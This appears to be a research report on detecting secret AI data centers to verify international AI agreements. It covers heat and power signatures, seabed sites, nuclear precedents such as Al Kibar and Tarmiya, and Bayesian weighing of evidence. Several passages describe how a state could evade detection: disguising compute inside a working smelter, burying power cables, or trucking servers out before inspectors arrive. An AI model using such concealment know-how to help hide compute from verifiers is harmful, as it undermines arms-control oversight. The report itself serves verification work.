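The rest of the heat has to leave the site. If it were carried out by air warmed by 10°C and moving at 10 meters a second, the exhaust openings would need a total area of about 830 square meters, or three tennis courts. Water can carry the same heat through a pipe little more than a meter wide, so a searcher would also have to look for warm water in nearby rivers and lakes.

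Digging also produces rock that satellites can detect if it is piled outside. A hall with 20,000 square meters of floor and a 6-meter ceiling requires removing 120,000 cubic meters of rock, which takes up around 180,000 cubic meters once broken. Piled 5 meters deep, it would cover about 360 pixels in a free Sentinel-2 image. A new heap that size is informative in an empty valley, but much less so at a working mine.

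Abarbanel, Cornwall and colleagues (1999), in *Characterization of Underground Facilities*, reviewed the detection methods for JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government. They found no single method that could be relied on, but considered several promising:

- **Ground settlement.** Soil sinks by 1 to 10 centimeters over a shallow tunnel, and comparing radar images from different dates can show this. Above one British tunnel, 13 meters down in clay, the ground had sunk 2.2 centimeters after 23 days and 8 centimeters after 504. The examples are from soil, so they say little about a cavern in hard rock.
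- **Power lines.** The group heard a briefing on airborne magnetic sensors that could detect power lines up to 40 kilometers away, or buried 100 meters deep. Following a line could lead a searcher to the substation that supplies the site.
- **Vibration.** Instruments on the surface clearly recorded a 1 MW tunnel-boring machine about 50 meters below. Fans and pumps would produce much weaker signals, and ground sensors have to be within about a kilometer.

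They also calculated that someone on the ground 3 kilometers away, using a lens 6 centimeters across, could see the air shimmer above a vent whose exhaust was 30°C warmer than its surroundings. A satellite would struggle to see this, because the shimmer shows up best against a distant background and, seen from above, the ground is only a few meters behind the vent.

Searches for underground structures have had limited success. From 1974 to 1990, hundreds of South Korean and American personnel looked for North Korean tunnels under the border zone, using drilling rigs, aerial photographs and seismic sensors. They found four, mainly through luck, North Korean mistakes and information from defectors. Defectors said that North Korea had completed about a dozen tunnels by the 1970s. If so, the searchers missed about two-thirds, even though they could drill on their own side of the border. Abarbanel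 and colleagues conclude that underground structures are very hard to find, especially below 30 meters.

More recent work hasn't solved the problem. In *Enhancing Deep Cavity Detection Using Orthogonal Measurement Techniques*, Howard, Wright and Howard call underground detection a "critical gap" and report that only shallow tunneling has been detected effectively. Their project, at an American government laboratory, ended in 2022. They flew heat sensors over a known tunnel in California's Mojave Desert to look for the slight difference it makes to the temperature of the ground above. The images didn't show where the tunnel ran, because the flights came at the wrong times and the sensors were noisier than expected. ASNT's *ORNL researchers detect tunnels sending sound upward* describes a more successful test, in which researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory located a tunnel by sending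 sound up from boreholes. This method requires drilling, so it is available to inspectors with permission to drill but not to satellite analysts.

A working data center should be easier to find than an empty tunnel because it uses power and gives off heat. The tunnel searches are therefore a better guide to the chance of finding a data center before it starts running than after.

### Sites that make their own power

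Koopmanschap and Barten note that a site of any size can avoid power monitoring by generating its own electricity, and that policies encouraging data centers to do this may make it look normal. But the fuel has to be delivered, and burning it adds heat. The table assumes generators that turn 36% of the gas's energy into electricity and trucks that each carry the liquefied equivalent of 24,000 cubic meters of gas.

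| Site | Facility power | Gas burned each day | Truckloads of gas | Solar farm needed instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 200 MW | 1.3 million m³ | 55 a day | 16–20 km² |
| 10,000 H100s | 20 MW | 130,000 m³ | 5 or 6 a day | 1.6–2 km² |
| 1,000 H100s | 2 MW | 13,000 m³ | 4 a week | 0.16–0.2 km² |

The largest site would almost certainly need a pipeline, and a satellite could photograph the pipeline's construction. The site's generators and computers together would give off about 550 MW of heat, and an infrared image could show the hot exhaust stacks. A satellite search for nitrogen dioxide would probably miss the site because it is much smaller than Southaven. The smallest site needs no more fuel than some ordinary businesses, so its deliveries and exhaust would attract little attention.

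A nuclear reactor needs no regular fuel deliveries. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites the reactors in American warships and submarines. There are at least 100 of them, and each can produce from tens to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. One of the largest, or several smaller ones, could supply 100,000 H100s. The site would still have to shed roughly 600 to 700 MW of heat, because a reactor turns only about a third of its heat into electricity. Very few countries can build such reactors, so a searcher would have a short list of shipyards and suppliers to watch.

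### Data centers on the seabed

Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents underwater. Such a site would draw 150 to 200 MW and consist of 75 to 100 pods of 2 MW each, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares. Nobody has built an underwater data center close to that size. Microsoft's Project Natick, a sealed steel capsule that spent two years on the seabed off Scotland, held 864 servers and drew 240 kW. A Chinese site near Shanghai was running at 2.3 MW in May 2026, but it is only partly submerged.

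The sea removes heat so well that a satellite would probably not notice it. Teague and colleagues estimate the warming with this formula, in watts and meters:

temperature rise = heat ÷ (4 million × current speed × width of site × depth of mixing)

Warming a cubic meter of seawater by 1°C takes about 4 million joules. If 200 MW of heat enters the sea across a width of 100 meters and mixes through a depth of 10 meters, a current of 0.17 meters a second limits the warming to 0.3°C. Coastal currents are usually faster, which would reduce the warming further, and the sea's surface temperature naturally varies by 0.3 to 0.5°C even in steadier regions. Averaging many clear images might reveal a smaller difference, although tides would keep moving the warm water. In a calm lake, the water near the site could warm by 0.7 to 2.4°C, so a thermal search that finds nothing there is stronger evidence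 against a site than the same result on an open coast.

Sound travels better than heat, but it is hard to attribute. The pods' transformers would hum at 100 or 120 cycles a second, as do ships, pumping stations and wind farms. Teague and colleagues estimate that a floating listening device could detect the pods from 5 to 20 kilometers away. At that range, the device would usually be inside the other state's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometers from the coast. An underwater drone with sonar could image the pods directly, but an alert navy would probably hear it.

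Building an underwater site would be much harder to hide than running it. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the heavy power cables the site would need. These ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can spot one that has stopped doing so. The steel pods would probably come from a few dozen large shipyards, which analysts can watch for unusual production. Analysts would miss a cable laid before they started watching, or one that passed for part of a wind farm.

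Maintenance could expose the site later. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate, 100,000 H100s would have about 47 a day. Technicians on land often fix such faults by reseating a cable or cleaning a connector, which nobody can do inside a sealed pod. The owner would have to install a lot of spare equipment or keep sending ships to raise the pods, and satellites could see the ships.

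Teague and colleagues therefore consider an underwater site less likely than one in a mine or an ordinary industrial building, where technicians can walk in. They base this ranking on cost and difficulty, without assigning probabilities. They still advise intelligence agencies to follow the technology and develop ways to detect it.

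## How covert nuclear sites were found: Natanz, Fordow, Al Kibar and earlier cases

There is no public record of anyone exposing a state's secret AI data center. The closest precedents are secret nuclear plants, which also take years to build and often need a lot of power or cooling. Enough have been found to show what first made people suspicious and how long it took to work out what a building was for.

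### Natanz

Around 2001, Iran began building a uranium enrichment plant near Natanz to house centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that concentrate the type of uranium needed for reactor fuel and bombs. The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, made the site public at a press conference in Washington on August 14, 2002. According to Gerami and Goldschmidt (2012), the group's spokesman described secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak, and front companies that bought equipment for them.

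American intelligence probably knew about Natanz before the exiles who often get the credit for finding it. In Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), the nuclear weapons analyst Jeffrey Lewis cites a trade press report from December 2002. Its sources said American analysts had grown more suspicious over about a year, based on reconnaissance images and records of Iran's purchases. In about mid-2002, the United States gave the site's coordinates to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear facilities, and the IAEA's director confirmed that timing. Lewis thinks someone then leaked the information to the exiles. The Christian Science Monitor's *Imminent Iran nuclear threat?* reports a widespread belief that the exiles' information came from Israeli intelligence, but the public evidence doesn't settle this.

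The exiles identified the right place but wrongly said the plant would make reactor fuel. The Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a Washington research group, used their information to locate the site and bought commercial satellite images of it. In December 2002, ISIS judged from the buildings that Natanz was more likely to be a centrifuge plant, which it was.

In Iran Watch's *Briefing by Spokesperson Richard Boucher on Developments in Iran's Nuclear Program*, the State Department's spokesman says the images appeared to show perhaps three large structures below ground level, and that Iran was already covering parts of the site with earth. Analysts who bought their first image a year later would have had much less evidence. IAEA inspectors visited in February 2003, after Iran had put off earlier visits.

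Iran argued that its secrecy broke no rule. As ISIS explains, Iran's agreement with the IAEA didn't require it to open a new plant to inspectors until six months before nuclear material arrived. An AI agreement with a similar rule would let a state finish building a data center in secret and declare it only shortly before the chips arrived.

### Fordow

Iran built a second enrichment plant, Fordow, in tunnels under a mountain near Qom. The leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced its existence on September 25, 2009. Four days earlier, Iran had told the IAEA in a short letter that it was building another enrichment plant.

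American officials said they had watched Fordow for several years before being sure of its purpose, since a tunnel can have many uses. Iran told inspectors that work on the plant began in the second half of 2007, but the IAEA had commercial satellite images showing construction from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006. Both accounts could be true if Iran first dug the tunnels for something else. Identifying the plant therefore took between two and seven years, depending on the start date used.

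Iran's reason for sending the letter is also disputed. A senior American official said Iran wrote only because it had learned that the United States knew about the site, and Baker cites a press report that says the same. Common Dreams (2009) argues that American intelligence didn't know Iran's motive, and suggests Iran had become less afraid of an American air attack. If the official was right, a search can force a state to declare a site before anyone accuses it publicly.

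Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges. Centrifuges use little electricity, and the whole plant probably needed no more than a few megawatts, so a search of power records would have been unlikely to find it.

### Al Kibar

Syria began building a nuclear reactor with North Korean help in 2001 at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates in the eastern province of Deir ez-Zor. The U.S. government's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) describes how intelligence officials narrowed their search. In 2001 they learned that North Korean nuclear organizations were working with senior Syrians. By 2003 they thought the work was probably nuclear but didn't know where it was. In 2005 they received indications of a project in Deir ez-Zor, searched satellite images of the region and noticed a large, unexplained building in a remote area.

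Syria had added thin outer walls and a light roof to hide the reactor building's outline, which resembled that of North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. The building stood in a canyon, and a bank of earth blocked the view from below. The officials could see no large power supply, ventilation system or cooling system. Archive images didn't help, because the only sharp ones showed a building that already looked finished from the outside.

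In the spring of 2007, the United States acquired dozens of photographs taken at ground level, some of them inside the building. They showed the reactor vessel under construction and the tubes for its fuel and control rods. Analysts confirmed that the photographs showed the same building as the satellite images by matching the windows, doors and holes in the walls. Officials refused to say who had obtained the photographs, but press accounts credit Israeli intelligence. Israel bombed the site on September 6, 2007, before Syria had loaded any fuel.

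By then the analysts also understood the cooling system. Pipes ran up the canyon from the Euphrates to an underground tank, and a separate pipe would have returned the warm water to the river. Someone looking only at the building, or looking for cooling towers, would have missed this.

The officials had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that it was part of a weapons program. They believed it was, because they could think of no other use for the plutonium it would produce, but they hadn't found a plant to extract the plutonium or any work on a bomb.

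Syria covered the ruins with tarpaulins, worked on them at night, blew up what was left on October 10 and buried the debris. President Bashar al-Assad said the site had been an unused military building. According to the Associated Press (2008), he asked whether anyone would leave a nuclear site in the open desert without anti-aircraft guns.

IAEA inspectors visited in June 2008. In IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. Much of its argument concerned water and power:

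- The river pumps could have cooled a reactor producing 25 MW of heat. The missile building that Syria described wouldn't have needed so much water.
- Syria said the pumps served a water treatment plant 5 kilometers away, but it connected them to that plant only after the bombing.
- Syria said the area had too little electricity for a reactor, but the site had buried high-voltage equipment.

The inspectors also found particles of processed uranium. Syria said the particles came from Israeli bombs, but the IAEA considered this unlikely because of the particles' shape and location.

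Final confirmation came only 15 years later, after Assad fell in December 2024 and the new authorities gave inspectors full access. Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) describes an excavation at the site that uncovered cooling equipment matching a reactor's. On September 1, 2026, almost 19 years after the strike, the IAEA confirmed that the building had been a reactor.

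### Tarmiya

Among these cases, the power supply of Iraq's Tarmiya plant most closely matches that of a large data center. Iraq built the plant in the late 1980s, 45 kilometers north of Baghdad, to enrich uranium with calutrons, machines that use strong magnets to separate the two main types of uranium atom. The method needs so much electricity that other countries had dropped it. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, by Davis and Kay, describes what they and other inspectors found there in 1991. The main building measured about 80 by 120 meters, and two smaller buildings beside it held 132 transformers of 1 MW each. A 175 MW substation supplied the site with about as much power as 100,000 H100s need.

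American planners noticed Tarmiya during the Gulf War early that year, but thought it might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. A pilot diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people hurrying to remove equipment. This convinced the planners that the site was important, and bombers destroyed it, although the planners still didn't know what it was for.

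The first inspectors after the war, in May 1991, ruled out centrifuges and missiles. During their visit, an Iraqi defector said he had worked as an electrical engineer on a huge calutron project. Analysts saw trucks moving large round objects that Iraq kept burying and digging up, and the Federation of American Scientists says these movements led to the positive identification. On June 28, inspectors arrived unannounced at a military compound. Iraqi guards fired at them as they photographed a convoy of about 100 trucks leaving through the desert with the equipment. Iraq then admitted to the program.

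Several things had kept Tarmiya from being identified. Its electricity arrived through an underground cable from a substation several kilometers away, so no line of towers led to it. It had no air defenses or rows of fences, because the whole surrounding area was closed to outsiders. By Assad's argument about anti-aircraft guns, Tarmiya would not have been a nuclear site either. Iraq ordered the iron cores for the magnets from European foundries in a rough form that revealed little about their purpose, then finished them at home. exportcontrols.info's *EMIS Procurement* describes this approach as highly successful in keeping the program secret.

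The biggest obstacle was that hardly anyone was looking for calutrons. Davis and Kay call this a major error by intelligence agencies, the IAEA and outside experts. Even after the first inspections, some experts found it hard to believe that Iraq had used them. Gsponer (2001) disputes that nobody knew, and says he worked out in 1979 that Iraq meant to use calutrons. But he didn't write his report until 1995, so his account is weak evidence of what governments could have known.

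Only 8 of the 70 machines planned for the main building were running when the war began. If power use rose in proportion to the number of machines, they were drawing about 20 MW rather than 175 MW, or 0.2% of Iraq's generating capacity of roughly 9,000 MW. Nobody could have found a load that small in national statistics. The substation and transformer buildings were visible in satellite images, but analysts failed to realize what so much equipment meant.

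### The magazine photograph

In 1959 the CIA showed that analysts could estimate a secret plant's power supply without going near it. In *The Decryption of a Picture*, Lowenhaupt describes how he and a colleague did it. In August 1958 Charles Reeves, who had once run the control room for Boston's electricity, showed him a photograph in the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk* of the control room for the Urals power grid. The region had several secret nuclear plants. A diagram of the grid covered the control room's wall, but censors had taped over the names and the meters.

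Reeves first identified one long panel by matching the lines leaving it to a drawing in a Soviet trade journal of a hydroelectric station near Perm. He then identified a second panel from published reports that two 220 kV lines ran from that station to a substation serving Sverdlovsk. A British delegation had counted five generators at one power station and eight at another, which matched two more panels with five and eight dots in the right places.

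Distances helped Reeves work out the part that the photograph had cut off. A Soviet anniversary book gave the length of the first line from the power station at Nizhnyaya Tura toward Sverdlovsk as 102 miles. He measured 102 miles along the railroad on a map and reached Verkh-Neyvinsk, where the Soviet Union had a uranium enrichment plant. Photographs from spy balloons showed the strips cut through the forest for power lines, and the width of a strip indicated how many lines it held.

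The work took five months. Reeves recalled using 103 Soviet publications, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war, four reports from delegations and about 25 local photographs. In April 1959 he concluded that seven 110 kV lines and three 220 kV lines supplied the enrichment plant with 1,000 MW, give or take 15%. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the plant that July, and the pictures showed that his estimate was about 10% too high.

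Reeves measured a plant that the CIA already knew about, so his success doesn't show that his method can find an unknown site. The plant was also an unusually easy target because it used roughly 15% of the region's generating capacity, which the CIA's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* puts at about 6,500 MW. CIA economists were meanwhile trying to estimate the same plants' electricity use from residual demand. Lowenhaupt says managers doubted that either method would work.

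Even good photographs could be slow to interpret. In the CIA's *Mission to Birch Woods*, Lowenhaupt writes that he had expected U-2 pictures of a nuclear plant to reveal its use of power and cooling water almost at once. It took months, because Soviet engineers had designed their plants differently from American ones. Most of the data centers that analysts have studied closely are American, so unfamiliar designs elsewhere could cause similar delays.

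### How long it took

| Site | Construction began | First suspicion | What identified it | Time from start | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | About 2001 | Images and purchasing records, about 2001 | Commercial images, December 2002; visit, February 2003 | About 2 years | Front companies, buried halls |
| Fordow | Between 2002 and 2007 | Tunneling, several years before 2009 | Undisclosed intelligence, by September 2009 | 2 to 7 years | Mountain tunnels |
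| Al Kibar | 2001 | North Korean contacts, then an image in 2005 or 2006 | Photographs from inside, spring 2007 | 6 years | False walls and roof, buried pipes |
| Tarmiya | Late 1980s | Wartime images, early 1991 | Defector and inspections, mid-1991 | About 4 years | Buried power cable, disguised purchases |
| Verkh-Neyvinsk | 1946–47 | Before 1958 | Known before 1958; photographed July 1959 | 12 years at most | Forest, closed city, censorship |

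The start date for Verkh-Neyvinsk comes from *Cold War Atomic Intel*, which also describes how the Soviet Union left its nuclear cities off maps.

Satellite images helped in every case from Iraq onward, but they usually didn't show what the building was for. At Al Kibar and Tarmiya, analysts had seen the building but needed someone who knew the inside to identify it. Natanz comes closest to a success for images alone, but ISIS already knew where to look and suspected a nuclear plant. How the United States first noticed Natanz and Fordow is still secret, so one of those discoveries may have begun with an analyst spotting something odd in an image.

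Baker looked at the four countries where the IAEA has investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities, and found that routine inspections didn't provide the first lead in any of them. In Iran, North Korea and Syria, the IAEA started investigating mainly because intelligence agencies told it where to look. In Iraq, it had special powers after the Gulf War.

These delays would be a serious problem in a search for AI data centers. If a state secretly built a data center in 20 months, the time Huawei's first building at Horinger took, and searchers took as long to identify it as they did Al Kibar, the state could train models there for more than four years before they found it. Only Natanz was found quickly enough for a rival to act at about the time such a data center would start work.

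### Sites missing from the record

As with the illegal cryptocurrency mines, nobody knows how many secret sites searchers have missed. Suppose they find half of all sites after three years and never find the rest. A list of discovered sites would then show an average delay of three years and no failures. It would also not yet include sites that take decades to find. The true delays are therefore probably longer than the table suggests.

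Governments' silence has the opposite effect and can make searchers look slower and less successful in the public record than they are. The United States watched both Iranian plants for some time before it told the public, and intelligence agencies may have found other sites that they never mentioned.

A fairer test is to look at countries whose secrets came out for reasons mostly unrelated to the search, such as a lost war or a revolution, because inspectors can then compare what existed with what outsiders had known. In Iraq, outsiders had failed to recognize both the plant at Tarmiya and an identical one at Ash Sharqat. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reports that the Pentagon left a third site, Furat, off its target list because it looked like a general industrial facility, when it was reportedly making centrifuges.

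The Syrian case is more mixed. By 2008 foreign intelligence agencies had told the IAEA about the reactor and three related locations. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025) reports that inspectors found uranium in samples taken in 2024 from three locations connected with the reactor, presumably the same ones. But the agencies had not publicly identified where Syria kept the fuel. When a reporter at the 2008 briefing asked where Syria would get its uranium, the officials had nothing they could share.

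Syria's new government disclosed the store in a letter on July 17, 2026. Inspectors confirmed about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, including 55 tonnes of finished fuel rods (Murphy 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) reports that Israel and the United States had been watching a storage site called "Site 99" for two years. The letter may therefore not have surprised them, but they seem to have been less sure what the site held. American officials had described the material as yellowcake, a powder made from uranium ore (Davenport 2026, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*).

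The store was much harder to find than the reactor because metal in a warehouse needs no cooling and very little power. AI chips in storage would be just as hard to find.

Baker argues that few nuclear weapons programs have stayed secret for good. States usually want their rivals to know that they have the bomb, and new leaders sometimes reveal what old ones did. Of the ten states widely thought to have acquired nuclear weapons, only Israel and South Africa were slow to say so. A state would have less reason to reveal a secret data center, since it could use a powerful model openly and claim to have trained it elsewhere. A list of discovered AI sites might therefore leave out a larger share of the real ones than a list of discovered nuclear sites does.

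### What differs for an AI data center

Power and heat should make a large AI data center easier to find than most of these nuclear sites. Al Kibar would have produced 25 MW of heat, as much as a site with about 13,000 H100s. Removing that heat takes about 0.6 cubic meters of river water a second if the water warms by 10°C, and Syria could carry that much in pipes that were easy to bury. A site with 100,000 H100s would need seven or eight times as much water. It would also need a power connection of about 200 MW, while a reactor like Al Kibar uses little electricity.

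But the nuclear cases provide little evidence about this advantage, because Al Kibar never ran, Natanz and Fordow were unfinished when they became public, and Tarmiya was only starting up. Searchers had to recognize these sites from construction, purchases and people. Like the tunnel searches, these cases are a better guide to finding a data center before it starts running than after.

Tarmiya shows the risk of relying too much on size. It had the power supply of a large AI data center, yet governments with the best satellites didn't recognize it, partly because they weren't expecting calutrons. Anyone searching for AI data centers knows roughly what one looks like, but a state could gain some of Iraq's advantage by choosing an unusual design.

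AI computing also leaves no radioactive traces, either at the site or on the people who work there. Uranium particles contradicted Syria's story after Syria had demolished the reactor and buried the remains, and inspectors were still finding uranium at related sites 17 years after the strike. Gresham describes how the CIA tested a fur hat during the Cold War that had belonged to a man from the Tomsk area. Contamination on the hat gave the final proof of a nuclear site there.

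An owner who expected inspectors could therefore remove the best evidence, the servers. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so the servers for 100,000 chips weigh around 1,600 tonnes. That is about 80 20-tonne truckloads, slightly fewer than Iraq sent into the desert. The chillers and transformers would take much longer to move, but they would show only that the building had once held something that used a lot of power. To catch the servers leaving, inspectors would need to watch the exits from the moment they asked to enter.

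The other major difference is that data centers have many more innocent lookalikes. The world has several hundred working nuclear reactors, and almost all of them are on public lists, so an unlisted reactor is suspicious in itself. There are tens of thousands of data centers, and many owners keep quiet about them for ordinary commercial reasons. Photographs from inside Al Kibar settled what the building was, but inspectors with a photograph of racks in an unlisted data center would still have to work out whether the racks held AI chips, how many there were and whether anyone had been required to declare them.

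## Weighing the evidence and judging a claim that nothing is hidden

A photograph from inside a hidden server hall would settle most questions, but searchers seldom have one. They are more likely to have a steady load that nobody can explain, some warm chillers and a gap in the count of chips, all of which can have innocent causes. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows how much such signs are worth:

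odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The prior probability is the chance that a site is a target before anyone has examined it, and it determines the starting odds. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence at a real target divided by the chance of seeing it at an innocent site. A sign equally common at both has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

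Some suspicious facts have a likelihood ratio close to 1. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* points out that a huge Chinese military complex has heavy security, room to expand and a lake that could cool computers and partly mask their heat. All of this would be about as likely if the complex held no AI chips. An unexplained 200 MW substation there would be much better evidence.

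### One target among 5,000 loads

Suppose a country has 5,000 large, steady electrical loads, and one of them is a hidden AI data center. A detection method with a 2% false-alarm rate will flag about 100 of the other sites. If its miss rate is 30%, it has a 70% chance of flagging the data center. The likelihood ratio of a flag is therefore 0.70 ÷ 0.02, or 35. A flag raises the odds that a site is the data center from 1:4,999 to about 1:143, which is a probability of only 0.7%.

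More methods help a lot if their errors are independent. The table assumes that each one has the same two error rates.

| Methods that must all flag a site | Innocent sites flagged | Chance of catching the real site | Chance that a flagged site is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 70% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 2 | 49% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.04 | 34% | 90% |

A searcher who follows up only the sites flagged by all three methods will miss the real site two times in three. Following up every site flagged by any of the three cuts the miss rate to 2.7%, but leaves about 294 innocent sites to check. It makes sense to look more closely at a site after a single flag, but to require agreement between methods before accusing anyone.

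The 90% in the table applies only if the country definitely has a hidden site. If the chance of that is only 20%, a site with three flags is 63% likely to be the target.

The calculation also assumes that each method's false alarms are independent of the others', which is unrealistic. Suppose 40 of the 100 false alarms are cryptocurrency mines that set off all three methods. A site flagged by all three then has less than a 1% chance of being the target.

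Another picture of chillers wouldn't help with those 40. The searcher needs evidence that separates mines from AI data centers, such as whether a site keeps running when electricity prices rise. If 80% of AI data centers but only 4% of mines would keep running, then seeing a site do so would raise the chance that it's the target from 0.9% to about 15%.

### When one disguise defeats every method

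Three methods that each miss 30% of targets would together miss 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) if their failures were independent. But if the owner has put the chips in a working smelter, satellite images, heat readings and power records could all miss them for the same reason. The smelter is an old building that is expected to be hot, and its normal operation explains the power load.

The next table keeps each method's own miss rate at 30% and changes only the share of hidden sites with a disguise that defeats all three methods.

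| Hidden sites with such a disguise | Sites that all three methods miss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 30% |

In the last row, a searcher with three methods does no better than a searcher with one. Owners also choose their disguises, so a competent state would look for one that works against every method. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that a state cheating on a whole verification scheme will usually do so wherever it is least likely to get caught, so the scheme's chance of catching it is roughly that of its weakest part.

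Adding a method that fails for different reasons therefore helps more than adding another sensor. If a search misses 20% of sites because of a shared disguise, and human sources would expose half of all sites whatever they looked like, using both lowers the miss rate to 10%.

### How much it means to find nothing

A government's statement that it has no hidden data center is almost no evidence, because the government would say the same if it had one. A search that finds nothing can be strong evidence if its miss rate is low. The table gives the chance that a hidden site exists after such a search, assuming the searchers have cleared every false alarm.

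| Miss rate of the whole search | Prior 5% | Prior 20% | Prior 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 3% |
| 20% | 1% | 5% | 17% |
| 90% | 5% | 18% | 47% |

The prior for a country depends on whether it could get the chips, what it would gain and whether it has hidden such things before. Analysts will disagree about the prior, but after a good search their estimates may end up fairly close, as in the top row. A search that misses 90% of its targets will leave their estimates roughly unchanged.

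A search for small sites can easily fall in the bottom row. A claim that nothing is hidden has to give a minimum size, because the same search might justify "no site above 100 MW" but provide very little evidence about 5 MW sites. It should also give a date, because a large data center can be built in less than two years.

### Confirming a suspicion

The cheapest next step is to get sharper satellite images of the suspected sites. Images of all 294 wrongly suspected sites in the example would cost about $294,000 at the price used earlier, and would show that most are something ordinary. Analysts could then keep watching the few that remained with heat images taken on cold nights, and check archive images from before the roof went on.

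Human sources can provide information that satellites can't, because a large project needs many people. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers on three older AI models and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others, such as the people who built and maintained the data centers.

If each of 300 people had an independent 0.1% chance of telling an outsider each year, the chance that at least one would talk is 26% in the first year and 70% over four years. With 1,000 people, it is 63% in the first year. A state would lower these odds by choosing loyal staff, watching them and telling most of them very little. It may also need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

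Under a treaty, inspectors could make it easier for employees to speak up. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees privately check some of their employer's declarations for false claims. Regular in-person meetings would make it harder for a state to silence them, and the program could offer anonymity and rewards. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies. It is unclear how well either approach would work against a small, carefully chosen group.

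Asking the owner for an explanation is useful even if the answer is a lie, because it gives analysts something to check. Syria's account of its river pumps became part of the case against it. If the owner says a building is a cold store, analysts can ask what it stores and watch for delivery trucks.

The last step is to inspect the building from the inside. Nuclear inspectors visit some facilities during construction and compare them with the declared design to check for hidden rooms or pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same at declared AI data centers. At an undeclared site, inspectors would have to count the chips and find out who owned them. If doubts remained, the next steps on Baker and colleagues' list are to demand a temporary pause in computing and then impose partial penalties.

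An owner may also refuse to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could treat refusal as a violation in itself and presume that it hides a worse one, as nuclear inspectors can. But a refusal is weaker evidence than that rule suggests, because the state might be keeping an ordinary military secret in the building. If 90% of guilty owners and 30% of innocent ones would refuse, the likelihood ratio is only 3.

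### The cost of a wrong accusation

How sure a searcher needs to be depends on what happens next. In a simple model, it is worth acting when:

chance that the site is real > C ÷ (C + L)

C is the harm done by acting against an innocent site, and L is the harm done by leaving a real one alone. If a wasted inspection does a hundredth of the harm of a missed data center, it is worth inspecting any site with more than a 1% chance of being real. If sabotaging an innocent factory does three times the harm of a missed data center, sabotage requires a chance above 75%. A site with three flags in the first example has a 90% chance of being real, which is enough to justify sabotage. Once the 40 cryptocurrency mines are included, the same three flags wouldn't justify even an inspection.

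Governments have made confident accusations that turned out to be wrong. In 1993 the United States said a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, but a search in a Saudi port found none. In 1998 American officials suspected that North Korea was building an underground nuclear facility at Kumchang-ri. Inspectors who visited the following May, after months of negotiation, found unfinished and mostly empty tunnels. The United States lost some credibility and wasted some bargaining effort through these two mistakes. In 2003 it invaded Iraq, largely because it wrongly believed that Iraq still had weapons of mass destruction.

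A correct accusation can also do harm, because explaining the evidence can expose a human source or show the owner which part of the disguise failed. Either will make the next site harder to find.

### How much computing a state might divert

*AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, comes with one of the few published estimates of how much computing a state could hide. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development under a policy called Plan A. *AI 2040* is mainly a recommendation, but it presents the policy's effects as predictions.

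The supplement *Covert AI Projects* considers how many chips China could divert. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, a competent effort that began a year before the deal could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

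That is as much computing power as Colossus 2, the largest known data center, has today. It would be a small share of the total in 2029, when the scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world. At a single site, the chips would need around 300 MW of IT power, even at the efficiency Epoch AI projects for Google's fifth Omaha building. China would therefore have to disguise a very large site or split the chips among many smaller ones.

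The range assumes that the United States carries out the policy competently and that there is only a year of preparation. A state that started earlier might get more. Epoch AI's central estimate is that China had smuggled in about 3% of the world's computing power by the end of 2025, which is more than twice the top of the range. But many of those chips are probably in ordinary commercial data centers that inspectors could find.

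*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by someone who contributed some of the scenario's text, estimates that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in giant data centers, and governments could trace the rest through sales records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, say that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centers that could be declared. Both figures are far above the 46% of deployed capacity that Epoch AI has mapped, but they describe what governments might achieve with access to owners and sales records, which outside analysts don't have.

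*Introducing Plan A* also says that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5% of China's chips under inspection. This doesn't follow from the 1.4% estimate, which is a share of the world's computing power rather than China's. China had roughly a tenth of the world total at the end of 2025. If that were still true in 2029, the estimate would equal about 14% of China's computing power.

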